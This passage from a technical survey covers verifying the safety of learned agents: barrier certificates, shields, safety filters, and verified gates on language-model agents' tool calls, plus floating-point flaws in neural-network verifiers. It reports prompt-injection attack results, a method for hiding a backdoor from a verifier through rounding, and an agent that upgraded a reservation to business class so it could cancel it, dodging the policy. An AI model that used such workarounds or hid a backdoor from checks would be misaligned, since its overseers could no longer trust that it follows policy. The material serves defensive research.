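| Peruffo | 8 | 1.0 s, 100% | 47.7 s, 80% |
| Ratschan | 9 | 1.1 s, 100% | 1.6 s, 100% |

Set-based training succeeded every time on all 13 systems, though FOSSIL was faster on four of them. The system that took longest had only two variables, so the form of the equations mattered more than the number of variables. The networks were tiny, with about ten units at most. The method was also sensitive to the choice of network and settings. In a separate comparison of 12 such combinations on the Exponential system, the success rate ranged from 0 to 90%.

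Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, verified much larger networks, but did not have to train them in the same process. *Control barrier functions* require only that some available action keeps the state inside the set, so they don't depend on a particular policy. The team verified six networks on a desktop computer by using linear relaxation and splitting the state space into small pieces. dReal, an older general-purpose solver, could verify only two of the six, and took 635 and 1,820 seconds, compared with 1.7 and 5.8 for the new method. The largest network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, took the new method 145 seconds. A network with only two layers of 64 units took 2,147 seconds and required about three million pieces.

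*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a ReLU network to be a barrier, so its algorithm can also show that a candidate is not one. However, Marzari and colleagues observe that learned certificates shift the burden of verification without removing it. In a proof about a learned agent, f must also include the policy network, which adds its own approximation errors.

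### When the system is random

Suppose a robot stands k metres from the edge of a loading dock. At each step it moves a metre away from the edge with probability 0.8 and slips a metre towards it with probability 0.2. It could fall, so no barrier can prove that it never will. A *supermartingale certificate* bounds the probability instead. It is a function B with these properties:

1. B is never negative.
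2. B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
3. From every safe state, the expected value of B after the next step is no higher than its present value.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most B(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state. This is because, if we stop each run as soon as it becomes unsafe, the expected value of B never rises above its initial value, B(x₀). B is at least 1 in every run that has become unsafe, so the total probability of those runs is at most B(x₀).

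For the loading dock, B(k) = 0.25ᵏ works. It equals 1 at the edge, and its expected value after a step is

0.8 × 0.25ᵏ⁺¹ + 0.2 × 0.25ᵏ⁻¹ = 0.25ᵏ.

A robot that starts 3 m from the edge therefore has at most a 1.6% chance of ever falling. The total risk stays this low because the robot tends to move away from the edge. If every action carried the same risk, the chance of a fall would approach certainty over time.

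If a wall stops the robot from going more than 5 m from the edge, the robot will almost certainly slip five times in a row eventually, so no certificate can give a useful bound on the probability of failure over unlimited time. A weaker certificate allows the expected value of B to rise by up to c per step, which bounds the probability of failure within T steps by B(x₀) + cT. Here the expected value rises only at the wall, by 0.0006. Starting from 3 m, the bound is about 2.1% for 10 steps and 7.4% for 100.

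Researchers learn these certificates with the same loop, except that the verifier has to bound an expected value. Certificates for very small probabilities can change steeply, which makes them hard to verify. In the example, B falls by a factor of four with each metre, but its logarithm falls in a straight line. In 2025, Thom Badings and colleagues used logarithmic certificates to verify neural-network policies.

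### Building a shield for a finite model

A barrier certificate can prove that a policy is safe, but it doesn't correct an unsafe one. A *shield* checks every action the agent proposes and blocks or replaces those that could break the specification. The bill-paying agent's daily limit test and the vehicle's braking rule are simple shields.

Suppose a delivery robot has to get from a hall to a yard and must never fall into a stairwell. It can take the following actions.

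| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | Wait | Hall |
| Hall | Take the long way | Yard |
| Hall | Take the ramp | Ramp |
| Ramp | Drive on | Yard (90%), ledge (10%) |
| Ledge | Reverse | Hall (80%), stairwell (20%) |
| Yard | Park | Yard |

The algorithm for building the shield starts with every state except the stairwell. In each round, it removes every state in which every action might lead outside the remaining set, and it stops when a round removes nothing. The first round removes the ledge, because its only action might end in the stairwell. The second removes the ramp, because its only action might end on the ledge. The third removes nothing, so the hall and the yard remain. These are the states from which the robot can stay safe for ever.

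The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the state inside this set, so in the hall it blocks the ramp. A check of only the next step would have allowed the ramp. The set is the largest inductive invariant that contains no unsafe state, so the shield blocks only what it must to guarantee safety.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted this construction to agents that are still learning. The paper treats shielding as a game in which the environment chooses what happens next and tries to force the agent into an unsafe state. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) explains that, in game theory terms, the shield is the winning strategy that leaves the agent the most choices.

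One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres per second flow in while a valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it earlier could drain the tank. The game had 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The agent could then learn to heat the water cheaply, a task the shield's model doesn't describe.

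### Probabilistic shields

The shield for the delivery robot would block the ramp even if the chance of landing on the ledge were one in a million. A *probabilistic shield* instead calculates, for each action, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. From the ledge, this probability is 20%. The ramp has a 10% chance of landing the robot on the ledge and adds no other risk, because a robot that gets back to the hall can wait there for ever. The probability for taking the ramp is thus 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so a threshold of 5% allows it and a threshold of 1% blocks it.

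Like any per-action limit, the threshold doesn't bound lifetime risk. A robot that always takes the ramp has a 51% chance of having fallen after 35 trips. A fixed threshold can also leave no permitted action. A threshold of 5% allows the robot to take the ramp, but it can then end up on the ledge, where its only action has a 20% risk. A relative threshold, such as "at most twice the risk of the safest action", always permits at least one action. But in the hall, where waiting has no risk, it would block the ramp however small the ramp's risk was.

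*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates most of this work for small grid worlds. Its software generates a model from the environment's program, and a model checker computes the risks once, before training. In one environment, the agent has to avoid an adversary, and the shield assumes the adversary moves in the worst possible way. The agent can then concentrate on its task instead of learning by trial and error how to avoid being caught.

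### Filters that change an action as little as possible

When actions are continuous, such as a speed or a steering angle, a *safety filter* can replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Suppose an agent controls a robot's velocity u towards a wall at distance d. A control barrier function for this system is B = d, where positive values are now safe, as Vertovec and colleagues define it. The filter requires

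(rate of change of B) + αB ≥ 0, which here means u ≤ αd.

The designer chooses the positive number α. With α = 1 and the robot 0.5 m from the wall, the filter allows a proposed velocity of 0.3 m/s but reduces 2 m/s to 0.5 m/s. The distance can shrink at a rate of at most α times its current value, so it never reaches zero.

For a wide class of systems, this requirement is linear in the action, so a computer can quickly find the closest safe action. It is harder to prove beforehand that every state with B ≥ 0 has an action that meets the requirement. Vertovec and colleagues verify this condition. If the agent controls the robot's acceleration instead of its velocity, B has to include the stopping distance, as the braking rule does.

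The value of α also affects how much the filter slows the agent down. Suppose the robot is 1 m from the wall, has to reach a shelf 0.1 m from the wall, and always proposes 2 m/s. It would take 0.45 seconds without a filter, 0.65 with α = 4 and 2.3 with α = 1. But the argument for safety relies on the filter acting continuously. If the filter updates only every half second, then with α = 4 it allows 2 m/s at a distance of 0.5 m, and the robot hits the wall before the next update. With α = 1, the robot covers only half its remaining distance to the wall before each update, so it stays safe.

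### What shields cost and what they prevent

Shielding can reduce reward by blocking a quicker route, but it can also help an agent learn by keeping it from wasting time on failures. Alshiekh and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded agents in two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In Seaquest, where the rules specified when a submarine had to surface, the shield prevented every violation without changing the score. Shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in every task, but the models were small and accurate, and the rules rarely conflicted with the task.

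Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues ran a broader test in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (AAMAS 2021). They wrote safety properties for about 30 Atari games, such as not letting a gun overheat, and tested agents that other researchers had trained to get high scores. The full version covers 43 properties and seven agents. Each game had 30 possible starting states and no randomness after that, so 30 runs were enough to establish whether an agent satisfied a property in that setting.

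The agents satisfied the property in only 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and property. All seven agents violated the same 24 properties, and only four properties held for all of them. Some properties were very demanding, such as always scoring a strike in bowling, but agents also violated easy ones. For example, all seven let the gun overheat, which they could have avoided by not firing. Agents with higher rewards tended to be safer (correlation 0.69), but a high reward did not make an agent reliably safe.

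Giacobbe and colleagues had no model of the games from which to compute a full shield, so their shield used the game emulator to look a few steps ahead. It picks the action the agent most prefers among those that begin a safe sequence of that length. With 18 possible actions at each step, looking five steps ahead can mean checking 1.9 million sequences, but the shield checks the agent's own plan first and usually needs far fewer.

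With this shield, agents trained with two algorithms, DQN and IQN, satisfied every property whose violations result from mistakes in the last ten frames, and the average reward rose slightly. But for 26 of the 43 properties with DQN and 21 with IQN, no run was safe, with or without the shield. In bowling, for example, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after a bad throw, so a shield that looks five steps ahead cannot prevent the miss.

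*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) describes a shield that looks further ahead, using a world model learned from the agent's experience and networks that estimate later costs. If the shield predicts a violation, it hands control to a backup policy trained to keep costs low. Because the world model is learned, the method gives probabilistic bounds on its predictions rather than an exact guarantee. Marzari and colleagues note that shields with safety guarantees have so far worked mainly in small, discrete environments.

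### What each method needs and how it fails

| | Barrier certificate | Shield for a finite model | Continuous filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies covered | The one in the proof | Any | Any |
| Model | Equations of motion, including the policy | All states and possible steps | Equations of motion, with the action left open |
| Work before deployment | Find and verify B | Compute the safe states | Find and verify B |
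| Work per action | None | Look up the allowed actions | Find the closest safe action |
| Fallback action | Not used | One in every safe state | One in every safe state |

Retraining the policy invalidates a barrier certificate but not a shield, which makes shields more practical for an agent that keeps learning. But shields rely on a finite model, and a model with ten variables that each take ten values has ten billion states. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore include only the variables that matter for safety.

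An exact shield always has a safe action available as long as the system starts in a safe state and behaves as the model allows. Shields that look only a few steps ahead lack this guarantee. When Giacobbe and colleagues' shield finds no safe sequence of actions, it lets the agent's original action through. A designer who uses such a shield on a physical robot should specify a fallback, such as braking, and check how often the robot will need it.

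All three methods can fail if the model is wrong. If the sloping floor pushes the corridor robot at a steady 2.1 m/s instead of at most 1.5 m/s, the robot drifts into the wall, even though the barrier x² − 3 was valid for the model. In the water tank, an inflow of 3 litres per second could cause an overflow after the shield allows the valve to open at 93 litres. The construction used by Alshiekh and colleagues also counts any behaviour that contradicts the model as a win for the agent, so the shield permits every action from then on. A deployed system therefore also needs a monitor that detects when the model no longer fits and switches to a fallback.

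Finally, an agent can learn to rely on the shield. If the shield replaces a dangerous action with a safe one and the agent receives the reward for the safe action, the agent has no reason to stop proposing the dangerous one, and will take it if somebody removes the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues also tried penalizing the agent for each correction, but this doesn't guarantee that the final policy is safe without the shield, so in both cases the shield has to stay on after training. In one of their grid worlds, the penalized agents settled on a slower route than the best agent trained without penalties.

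## Enforcing rules on the tool calls of language-model agents

A language model only produces text. When it works as an agent, other software reads the text and carries out any *tool calls* in it, which are structured requests to run a program, send a message or change a record, such as "refund order 17". Nobody can yet verify a large language model itself, but the software that carries out its tool calls is an ordinary program, and people know how to prove things about programs. If this software rejects every call that a rule forbids, the rule holds whatever the model writes. The software then acts like a shield for a controller, with rules that usually come from a written policy.

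### Proving the software instead of the model

*Containment Verification*, by Royce Moon and Lav Varshney, gives such a proof for PocketFlow, a small framework for building language-model agents. An agent in PocketFlow is a graph of steps, and after each step the framework follows the edge that matches the step's output.

Moon and Varshney write the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represent the model as a function without a body. The verifier can assume only that this function returns an *action*, a value of a fixed type that lists the kinds of request the framework accepts (four in PocketFlow). The proof therefore has to hold for any actions the model chooses, in any order, even if the model is following a fraudster's instructions.

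The policy concerns *boundary events*, which are effects that cross from the framework into the outside world. It is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on the state before a step, the action, the event and the state afterwards. In PocketFlow, the agent may read files only inside its workspace folder, call only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. When the framework rejects an action, it produces an event with no effect.

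Moon and Varshney then describe the framework twice, as a simple *specification* machine and as a more detailed *operational* machine. They connect the two by a *refinement*, which has three requirements:

1. The two machines start in matching states.
2. Whenever the operational machine takes a step, the specification machine can take a step with the same action that produces a matching event and ends in a matching state.
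3. If the specification machine's step obeys the policy, so does the operational machine's.

For the bill-payer's daily limit of £500, the specification machine might store only the total p paid that day, while the operational machine stores a list of the day's payments. Their states match when the list adds up to p. A request to pay £x adds x to p and to the list if the new total is at most 500, and otherwise changes nothing. The states match at the start of the day, when p is 0 and the list is empty, and every step keeps them matched. If the software instead deleted the oldest payment once the list had more than 50 entries, the list would then add up to less than p, so the states would no longer match and Dafny would reject the proof. Without attempting the proof, the developer might not notice that the agent could exceed its limit on a busy day.

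The main theorem is that if the specification machine obeys the policy for every sequence of actions, so does the operational machine. By the first two requirements, for any run of the operational machine, the specification machine has a run with the same actions that matches it at every step. That run obeys the policy, so by the third requirement the operational run does too. Dafny checks this argument and its premises. It uses an inductive invariant, such as p ≤ 500 in the example, to prove that the specification machine obeys the policy.

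Applying the theorem to a deployed agent also requires assuming *effect exclusivity*, meaning that the agent can affect the outside world only through actions that the framework checks. Even then, allowing a broad action weakens the guarantee. For example, if the agent may request any shell command, the theorem is still true, but nobody can write a policy that anticipates every command.

The developer also has to trust the policy, the definitions of "matching", Dafny itself and the code that turns the model's text into an action. These are the *trusted base*, the parts that must be correct for the proof to hold but that the proof does not check. Moon and Varshney argue that the guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable, because the model is not in the trusted base. This seems right for effects that pass through the four kinds of action. But they chose PocketFlow because it is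 minimal, and they leave frameworks with dozens of kinds of action, such as LangChain, for later work.

### Checking that the specification is not empty

Language models wrote the specification and the proof for PocketFlow, using between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens per run. Dafny can confirm that such a proof is valid, but that does not rule out a vacuous specification. As a precaution, the model that writes the safety property sees the framework's interface and a template, but not its code. Otherwise it could simply describe what the code does and present that as the rule. Each specification then has to pass three tests:

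1. Dafny can parse it and check its types within 30 seconds.
2. Verification fails when the invariant is reduced to a basic check of well-formedness and the supporting proofs are empty. If verification still succeeded, the specification would demand too little.
3. Verification fails when a language model plants a plausible error in the proof file.

Moon and Varshney tried this on two agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. For comparison, they also ran the model with access to the code. All the specifications passed the three tests, but one was partly empty. The template had no field for what the retrieval agent does. With access to the code, the model therefore left the nearest field blank, so a rule about every entry in that field was true only because there were no entries. Without access, it used the field to stand for the agent's own effect,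 which gave the rule some content.

To catch such vacuous rules, they propose a further test, that each field has an entry in some reachable state.

### From a written policy to a verdict

Suppose a shop's policy says "refund only a delivered order, once, after the customer confirms". Whoever formalizes this sentence has to settle what it leaves open. "Once" could apply to the whole order or to each item, and a confirmation could cover any amount or only the amount the customer saw. Let us allow one refund per order and require the customer to confirm the exact amount and payment method. The precondition for refund(o, x, m), a refund of £x for order o to payment method m, is then:

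status(o) = delivered, and no refund of o is on record, and an unused confirmation of exactly (o, x, m) is on record.

The order's status comes from the shop's database. The *gate*, the software that checks the calls, keeps the records of refunds and confirmations, which the model cannot edit. Suppose order 17 has arrived, order 18 is still in transit, and the customer has confirmed a £40 refund to her card for order 17. The agent then makes four calls in a row.

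| Call | Relevant stored state | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| refund(18, 25, card) | Order 18 is in transit | Deny |
| refund(17, 60, card) | The confirmation is for £40 | Deny |
| refund(17, 40, card) | Delivered, no earlier refund, matching confirmation | Allow |
| refund(17, 40, card) | A refund of order 17 is on record | Deny |

The last verdict depends on when the gate records a refund. Suppose the payment service times out during the third call, and nobody knows whether the money moved. If the gate recorded just the successful refunds, the need for a new confirmation would be the only barrier to a repeated call, and a customer who clicked "confirm" again could receive £80. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that avoids this by recording each call before the tool runs and keeping the record if the outcome is unknown.

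Their gate also ties each confirmation to the exact action and to what the customer saw, and accepts it only once. A claim that the customer has already agreed does not count as evidence, whether the agent writes it or reads it in an email.

Whatever the agent does, the precondition maintains the inductive invariant that each order has at most one refund on record and each refund has used up its own confirmation.

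### How different systems write and check rules

LEANGUARD's rules are programs in Lean, a language in which people can also write proofs for a computer to check. *Permits* say which calls the agent may make at all, *requirements* add conditions, and *forbids* rule calls out. The gate allows a call only if

at least one permit applies, every requirement holds, no forbid applies, and no rule produces an error.

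The last condition covers missing data. Suppose a rule allows refunds unless the order has a fraud flag, and the database returns no value for the flag. A program that treats a missing value as "false" would allow the refund, but LEANGUARD treats it as an error and denies the call.

Its rules can also refer to the past, for example by requiring that the agent has already looked up an order. Sankar and colleagues prove that, for every history of calls, the program that evaluates the rules gives the verdict their mathematical definition requires. The proof does not cover the translation of the written policy into rules, which a language model drafted and people corrected by hand. For three areas of customer service, this produced 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean.

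If calls are checked one at a time, an agent can make a permitted call that leaves it unable to finish the task within the rules. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the agent write a plan, in the form of a small program with branches, before it uses any tools. The Dafny verifier checks that each call satisfies its tool's precondition, that the plan never gets stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy. In one example, the plan looks up a flight reservation, checks that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and cancels it. Dafny rejects the plan because the policy also requires a check that the customer has not already flown part of the trip. The agent then receives the error and tries again.

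A plan also makes it possible to enforce rules about future actions. For example, Soteria requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A gate cannot check this rule when the agent proposes the write, because the read has not happened yet, but a verifier can check that the read follows on every path through the plan. Since the model may not follow its plan, Soteria also monitors every call as it happens and checks for unmet obligations at the end.

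*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to propose rules, without a theorem prover or solver. The model reads the policy five times, choosing from a fixed list of conditions each time. The system compares each proposed rule with the tool descriptions and keeps those that a majority of the readings produce. This simple comparison finds serious errors. For example, the model turned an instruction to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation into a rule that blocked all tools until authentication, including the two that perform it. No conversation could have continued under this rule, and the compiler repaired it by exempting those two tools.

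Structural defects like this appeared in 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline (37%) and 7 of 53 for a shop (13%). Rules from a much larger model had some of the same kinds of defect, so the checks may still be necessary with a better model.

Yu and colleagues also describe two systems that rely more on formal tools. Mondl and colleagues have a language model translate an agent's instructions into Cedar, a language for access rules. Cedar's analyzer then looks for vacuous or conflicting policies, and the model revises them. Winston and colleagues use human guidance to translate policies into logical constraints, then run a solver on them at every tool call.

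| System | Form of the rules | Check before use | Check at each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketFlow proof | Conditions on events, in Dafny | Proof about the framework | Run the verified framework |
| LEANGUARD | Lean programs | Proof about the evaluator, human review of the rules | Evaluate the rules on the database and history |
| Soteria | Formulas about sequences of calls | Proof about each plan, human review of the rules | Evaluate the formulas on the calls so far |
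| NOMOS | Conditions from a fixed list | Comparison with tool descriptions, replay of old runs | Evaluate the conditions on stored facts |
| Cedar translation | Cedar policies | Search for vacuous and conflicting policies | Evaluate the policies |
| Solver-based system | Logical constraints | Human guidance during translation | Run the solver |

LEANGUARD's proof covers only how the gate evaluates rules, so it would hold even for a foolish policy. Soteria's proofs cover plans, which an agent can depart from. For all of these systems, only experiments can show how often agents break rules without a gate and whether they can still do their work with one.

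### Results on τ²-bench

Three of these systems have results on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that succeeds τ-bench. The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools, and talks to a customer played by a language model. The benchmark usually scores the agent by whether the database ends up in the right state, so an agent can break the policy and still succeed at the task.

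| Experiment | Violations without the gate | Violations with it | Task success without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEANGUARD, five Qwen models | At least 33 calls in 1,390 runs | 0 | 72.7% → 70.9% |
| Soteria, airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 in 50 tasks | 0 | 64.0% → 88.0% |
| Soteria, retail, Claude Opus 4.6 | 17 in 114 tasks | 0 | 53.5% → 90.4% |
| NOMOS, airline, gemma-4-26B | 234 of 353 changes | 3 of 116 | 39.2% → 47.6% |
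| NOMOS, retail, gemma-4-26B | 188 of 611 changes | 40 of 582 | 52.4% → 50.2% |

("Changes" are calls to tools that can alter the database.)

The zeros are less informative than they look because Sankar and colleagues and He and colleagues count violations using the same rules that their gates enforce, so a gate that works as designed must score zero. Yu and colleagues count violations using separate rules that they wrote by hand, which can reveal what the gate missed. Of the 40 remaining violations in retail, 21 broke two parts of the policy that the language model had never turned into rules.

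The counts without a gate differ so much partly because each group treats confirmations differently. In NOMOS, the most common violation was changing a record without the customer's confirmation. Sankar and colleagues could not check confirmations when they replayed the unguarded runs, so their figure is "at least" 33. For the same airline runs without NOMOS, the violation rate falls from 66.3% to 36.8% if one confirmation may cover several changes announced together. Soteria's perfect score does not cover confirmations. Its published formulas for the airline and retail tasks contain no rule about them, presumably because the formulas describe only tool calls and customers confirm in conversation.

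A gate can also stop an agent from finishing its work. When LEANGUARD only refused calls, task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9%. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9%, which is not significantly different from the rate without the gate. But even with the hints, success in retail fell from 73.9% to 66.0%, and small gains in the other two areas only partly offset this drop. The hints helped agents recover. In 48 cases, up from 34, an agent met the missing requirement and then made the call successfully.

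Sankar and colleagues also tested whether Lean could correct a call without the model. In 88 of the 252 denials caused by a wrong argument, such as the wrong card for a refund, Lean found an alternative and proved that the policy allowed it. The search took a median of 2 milliseconds. They ran the test on recorded calls, so no agent has yet used these corrections.

Soteria's large gains seem to come mainly from giving the agent a plan. Without one, Claude Opus 4.6 often gathered everything it needed for a retail task and then transferred the customer to a human. He and colleagues also added Soteria's components one at a time in the airline tasks, using GPT-5.4-mini. There were 13 violations with unverified plans and 12 with verified plans that had reusable parts. The number fell to zero only when they added the run-time monitor, which provides Soteria's guarantee by checking each call.

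Soteria's lead over other monitors is also smaller than the main results suggest. In five repeated runs with fewer attempts at planning, Soteria completed 50.8% of airline tasks without a violation. AgentSpec, an earlier system that checks calls against rules, completed 48.0%, and the confidence intervals overlap. In the main airline experiment with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria cost 12.5 cents per task, compared with 3.1 cents for an agent with no gate.

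NOMOS improved reliability more than single-attempt success. In the airline tasks, the estimated chance of completing a task in all three attempts rose from 23% to 37%, while the gain in success on a single attempt was not statistically significant. The agent also made far fewer changes because the gate refused 226 that it attempted.

### Gates under attack

Gates may be more valuable when someone is trying to misuse the agent. In a *prompt injection*, for example, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Sankar and colleagues tested LEANGUARD on DTap, a benchmark that includes both these indirect attacks and direct ones. The gate reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%.

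However, the agents in this test had permission only to read records, so their success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom tasks better show what a well-fitted gate can achieve, because they rarely require changes. On those tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while the success rate on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75%.

Yu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the banking tasks of AgentDojo, another benchmark for prompt injection. NOMOS reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 46.5% without a gate to zero, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. The main rule blocks payments to any account that the user has neither named nor paid before. In one legitimate task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appears only in the bill itself. The gate blocks this payment because it cannot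 distinguish a real bill from an attacker's instruction, so a bill-paying agent would have the same problem with every new creditor.

### What a working gate can still let through

A rule can pass every structural check and still mean the wrong thing. For example, the NOMOS compiler turned an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues look for such errors by replaying the rules over recorded runs of an agent without a gate. This rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs, so the error was easy to spot.

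Replay cannot find an overly loose rule in the same way, because such a rule blocks too little. For example, Soteria's airline policy allows compensation of $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The published formulas require one of these amounts and a flight that was either cancelled or delayed, but they do not link the amount to what happened to the flight. An agent could therefore pay $100 per passenger for a delay without breaking any formula.

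He and colleagues tried to prevent such errors by comparing their formulas with the policy clause by clause, which took a few hours per benchmark. They also corrected some formulas while auditing the results. Sankar and colleagues also rely on human review and acknowledge that their proofs cannot reveal a mistake in the translation.

Even a perfect translation depends on accurate facts. If a courier marks order 18 as delivered after leaving it at the wrong address, the refund rule treats it as delivered. In the LEANGUARD experiments, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and it sometimes recorded the customer's approval but left out their limit on the payment. The theorem guarantees only that a matching, unused confirmation is on record. Sankar and colleagues therefore restrict where facts can come from, and they state that the proof does not cover turning a conversation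 into a record of consent. Soteria stops the run if a tool's result contradicts the tool's description, which catches some errors but not a false status that looks normal.

An agent can also reach a bad result through calls that are each permitted. In one airline run without a gate, the agent was trying to cancel a reservation that might not have been eligible. Business-class reservations are eligible, so it upgraded the reservation to business class and then cancelled it. τ²-bench gave this run full marks, but He and colleagues call the upgrade a workaround that the policy does not permit. They point out that Soteria would have blocked the cancellation because the agent had not checked whether the customer had already flown. But the published formulas would allow an agent to upgrade the reservation, look it up again, make that check and cancel. A rule based on the reservation's class at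 the start of the conversation would prevent this, but someone would first have to think of the workaround.

Similarly, in 8 of 288 attacks in the banking tests, the agent made the payment the attacker had asked for, but to someone the user had paid before. The benchmark counted these attacks as failures because the attacker received nothing, although the user still lost money on a payment they had not requested. Yu and colleagues report these payments separately and note that the policy permits them.

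Finally, some harm lies entirely in what the agent says. In 289 of the DTap attacks, the attacker succeeded even though LEANGUARD had allowed no call that changed anything. In 158 of these, it had allowed no calls. For example, agents misstated the amount of a bill or gave a manipulated diagnosis. Attacks that the benchmark judged only on the text of the reply succeeded 30.2% of the time with LEANGUARD and 41.0% without it.

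Sankar and colleagues place such harm outside the scope of their method, as do Moon and Varshney, who suggest combining a verified framework with statistical bounds on what the model writes. A developer could also have the agent send messages through a tool call and check the recipient, but that check would not stop the agent from sending a false diagnosis to the right patient.

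## Checking that the proof applies to the deployed system

The refund gate can work exactly as its proof describes and still refund an order wrongly, because the proof assumes that the courier's delivery record is correct. Every proof about a learned agent depends on assumptions about how the computer does arithmetic, how the environment responds, what the sensors report, and which routes the agent has to the outside world. Checking them in that order makes sense because the arithmetic is the easiest to test in a laboratory and the agent's routes to the outside world are the hardest.

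### Rounding errors

Most verifiers model arithmetic on exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common 64-bit format, (10²⁰ + 2020) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 2020 gives 2020.

Rounding can also break a property that is easy to prove for exact arithmetic. Some networks use the function x/(|x| + 1) in place of S-shaped functions called sigmoids because it takes less computation. In exact arithmetic, this function never decreases as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample in 32-bit arithmetic. The result is 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, because adding 1 rounds the denominator up.

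Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to refute guarantees from MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just certify that no small change would alter its label. They then applied the allowed change that came closest to altering the label and adjusted the resulting image's pixels by about two ten-millionths, looking for rounding errors that would change the label. They tried this on 64 images with five standard ways of running the network, and found a misclassified image in 82 of the 320 cases. 32 of them came from one fast method of computing convolutions that has larger rounding errors than the others.

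The darkened images were artificial, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) later described misclassified images within the certified distance of unaltered test images.

A network's designer can do much more damage. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with a unit that adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is larger than 2⁵³. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1. If the verifier's solver adds it earlier, the 1 is lost to rounding and the sum is 0. The unit therefore acts as a switch that is on in the deployed network and off in the verifier's analysis. MIPVerify wrongly passed this network at all 8,500 settings tested, with each of three solvers.

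An attacker can use the switch to hide a backdoor. For example, they could make a digit classifier misbehave whenever the top left pixel, which is black in every normal image, is slightly bright. Zombori and colleagues also spread the large weight over 20 or 50 layers to make it harder to notice. They defend against the attack by changing all the weights very slightly, which stops the large numbers from cancelling exactly. They expect other attacks of this kind to get past this defence.

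### Proofs that allow for rounding

Jia and Rinard warn that leaving a safety margin for rounding error guarantees nothing unless somebody has bounded that error, because an attacker can increase it by scaling up the network's scores. An example of such a margin is verifying the property for noise of up to 0.1 and claiming it only for noise of up to 0.09999.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, confirms this for a certifier that is itself formally verified and does exact arithmetic. It uses a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how fast the gap between the network's top score and another score can shrink as the input changes. The certifier accepts an input if

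gap > L × ε,

where ε is the size of the largest change to allow for. If the gap is 0.5, L is 1.5 and ε is 0.3, the input passes, because 0.5 exceeds 0.45.

For ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less. At the usual values of ε, a search of the test images found none. He then added a million to the output of every unit in one layer of a digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but for 24 of them Murray found a misclassified image within the certified distance. Using the same method on a network for colour photographs, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

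His remedy is to require gap > L × ε + E, where E bounds how far rounding can move the gap for any input within ε. If E is 0.1 in the example, the input needs a gap above 0.55 and no longer passes. The table shows the share of test images that each version both certified and classified correctly. The version in the last column uses a more precise copy of the network to measure some of the rounding error instead of assuming the worst case.

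| Images | Exact arithmetic assumed | 32-bit rounding covered | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothes) | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

The method takes milliseconds per image and rejects all the false certificates that Murray found. But in 16-bit arithmetic, the bound E is so large that the method certifies nothing. This is a serious limit because hardware for large models often uses 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers. Murray proved the theory with a theorem prover, but the program that applies it is unverified.

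According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV all assume real arithmetic. The 1,493 properties that α,β-CROWN proved in the 2025 competition are therefore properties of idealized networks. Bak and Tran partly avoided this problem in their aircraft study by running the networks on every rounded state. Their results carry over if the aircraft's computer gives the same outputs as theirs.

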